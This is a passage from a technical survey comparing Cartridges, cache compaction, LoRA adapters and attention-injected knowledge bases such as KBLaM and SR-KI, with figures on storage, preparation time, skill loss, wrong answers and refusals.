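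Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that LoRA's low rank protects general skills, since MLP adapters with as many parameters harmed those skills more. This is compatible with the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that LoRA prevents less than half of the loss of known facts, because an adapter may leave the model's arithmetic skills intact and still change which country it assigns to a city.

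The result conflicts with the original Cartridges paper. With a Llama model, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that larger LoRA adapters lowered the MMLU score from 54.7 to 45.3, while larger Cartridges lowered it only to 54.3. The models and training settings differed, and neither paper explains the reversal. On Gemma-3-12B, Cartridges lowered the mathematics score from 88.7 to 36.1 and the programming score from 83.5 to 54.4. The mathematics results varied by about 24 points, which suggests the training was unstable.

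An operator can limit the harm by loading a Cartridge only for questions about its document. That works for a search tool, but not for an assistant that writes code based on a technical manual.

### Storage, preparation and speed

The storage figures below are for one LongHealth record and follow from the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, at two bytes per number.

| Method | Storage | Preparation | Loss of general skills |
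|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | about 50 KB | none | none |
| Compaction, half length | 860 MB | seconds to minutes | none |
| Cartridge, half length | 860 MB | generated questions, then training | mild, mostly in programming |
| Cartridge, a hundredth | 19 MB | the same | larger in programming |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 226 MB | the same | none |
| MLP adapter, width 512 | 300 MB | the same | some |
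| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | the same | severe |

A cache grows with the length of the document, while a LoRA adapter of a given rank is always the same size. A cache compacted to half length therefore needs nearly four times as much space as LoRA for a patient record, but only a third as much for a FinQA extract.

Compaction is the quickest to prepare. For a 60,000-token record, the steps Zweiger and colleagues measured add up to about 15 seconds on one GPU for the fastest version and about 12 minutes for the most accurate. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight GPUs to train a Cartridge that matched the full text.

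When a question arrives, the system can load ten Cartridges, each a twentieth of the length of its document, in 30 to 50 milliseconds. Processing the same documents as text, about 120,000 tokens, takes 400 to 800 milliseconds. Ordinary retrieval would be faster than processing the full documents because it would insert only the ten passages, about 10,000 tokens, so Cartridges save less time over ordinary retrieval than these figures suggest.

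Prompt caching can also avoid reprocessing the text, but the full cache for 120,000 tokens is 20 times the size of those ten Cartridges. Unless the cache is already in the GPU's memory, loading it at the same speed would take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds, which is longer than processing the text again. LoRA leaves the shortest prompt, because the document takes up no cache positions.

### Wrong answers

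The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish false answers from refusals. Two of the benchmarks, LongHealth and QuALITY, are also multiple-choice, which gives models little opportunity to refuse.

One result in *Cartridges at Scale* comes closer to measuring hallucination. When the program loaded several LongHealth caches but left out the right one, accuracy fell to between 27% and 31%, compared with 37.5% when the model had no document. The model was probably answering from other patients' records, which in a hospital could be worse than having no record.

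Hardalov and colleagues also examined errors in nine FinQA Cartridges trained with the older method of generating questions. In one case, the model needed a figure of $6,900 from the accounts of an acquisition. It wrote 4,200, 6,000 and 3,000 in three runs. Each time it added up the parts and found that the total didn't match, but still gave the wrong answer. In another case, it gave the correct return on UPS shares but used the figure for the S&P 500 instead of the one for a transportation index.

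Many of these errors came from the training data. The generated questions were mostly about the prose, so the sales figures in a table for Lockheed Martin appeared in only 3% to 5% of the examples. The model failed all four test questions that needed them. Of 688 different numbers in the training data, 59% were not in the documents. Most of those were legitimate calculations or rounded figures, but 62 were invented. Accuracy on ten documents rose from 55.9% to 64.7%, close to the 66.8% for text, when a larger model wrote the questions, 20 at a time, and longer documents got more of them.

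### Knowledge bases injected through attention

Two other methods also add keys and values to the model's attention but don't need training for each document. They start from a knowledge base, a list of facts that each have a name, a property and a value. For example, a fact might have the name of a software tool, the property "purpose" and a description of that purpose as its value.

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) turns each fact into a "knowledge token". An embedding model converts the fact's name and property into one vector and its value into another. Trained matrices then convert these vectors into a key and a value for each attention layer. A question about that property produces queries that match the key, and the attention value supplies the answer. The team trained the matrices once, on about 120,000 facts written by GPT. After that, an operator can add or change a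 fact by computing one new knowledge token.

The question's tokens attend to the knowledge tokens, but the knowledge tokens don't attend to each other. With 10,000 facts and a 20-token question, each layer needs about 200,000 comparisons. If the facts were text of 30 tokens each, the prompt would have 300,000 tokens and each layer would need about 45 billion comparisons. *AtlasKV* (2025), a later method, reduces the growth further, to roughly the cube root of the number of facts.

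KBLaM has to fit each whole value into one vector. Wang and colleagues warn that it may fail to reproduce exact names and numbers, which makes it unsuitable for drug doses or legal citations. It also did worse on facts from real company emails than on the artificial facts it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues reported that KBLaM handled more than 10,000 facts with little loss. In *SR-KI*, Yu, Huang and Liu (2026) got a very different result when they trained KBLaM on facts from Wikidata, an open knowledge base. They gave each fact a random letter as its source label and asked the model for both the answer and the label. The table shows how often the model gave the right label.

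| Number of facts | Text in the prompt | KBLaM | SR-KI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.3% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | – | 78.2% | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | – | 0.9% | 78.0% |
| 40,000 | – | out of memory | 69.4% |

At 10,000 facts, KBLaM did worse than random guessing among 26 letters, so its output had probably broken down completely. SR-KI avoids this by training the attention itself. The team found that a correct fact had the most effect at the 25th layer, and trained that layer to give the right facts more attention than similar wrong ones. The model still relies on retrieval, but does it internally, by keeping only the 100 facts with the most attention and using them in all later layers.

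The labels are of limited use as citations because 26 letters can't uniquely identify 40,000 facts. Text was also better at reproducing the answers. With 100 facts, its answers scored 0.99 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 0.87 for KBLaM and 0.85 for SR-KI.

Unlike the Amazon comparison, both studies tested whether the model declines to answer when the fact is missing. They trained it to reply that it couldn't find the information. Wang and colleagues found that KBLaM kept declining unanswerable questions as the knowledge base grew, but also began to refuse questions it could have answered. Yu and colleagues found that with more than 1,000 facts, models using either method had trouble declining unanswerable questions, and that training the attention made refusals less reliable. They consider this drawback minor compared with the gain in accuracy, but it is serious for anyone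 trying to reduce hallucination, because a larger knowledge base makes the model more likely to answer from the wrong fact.
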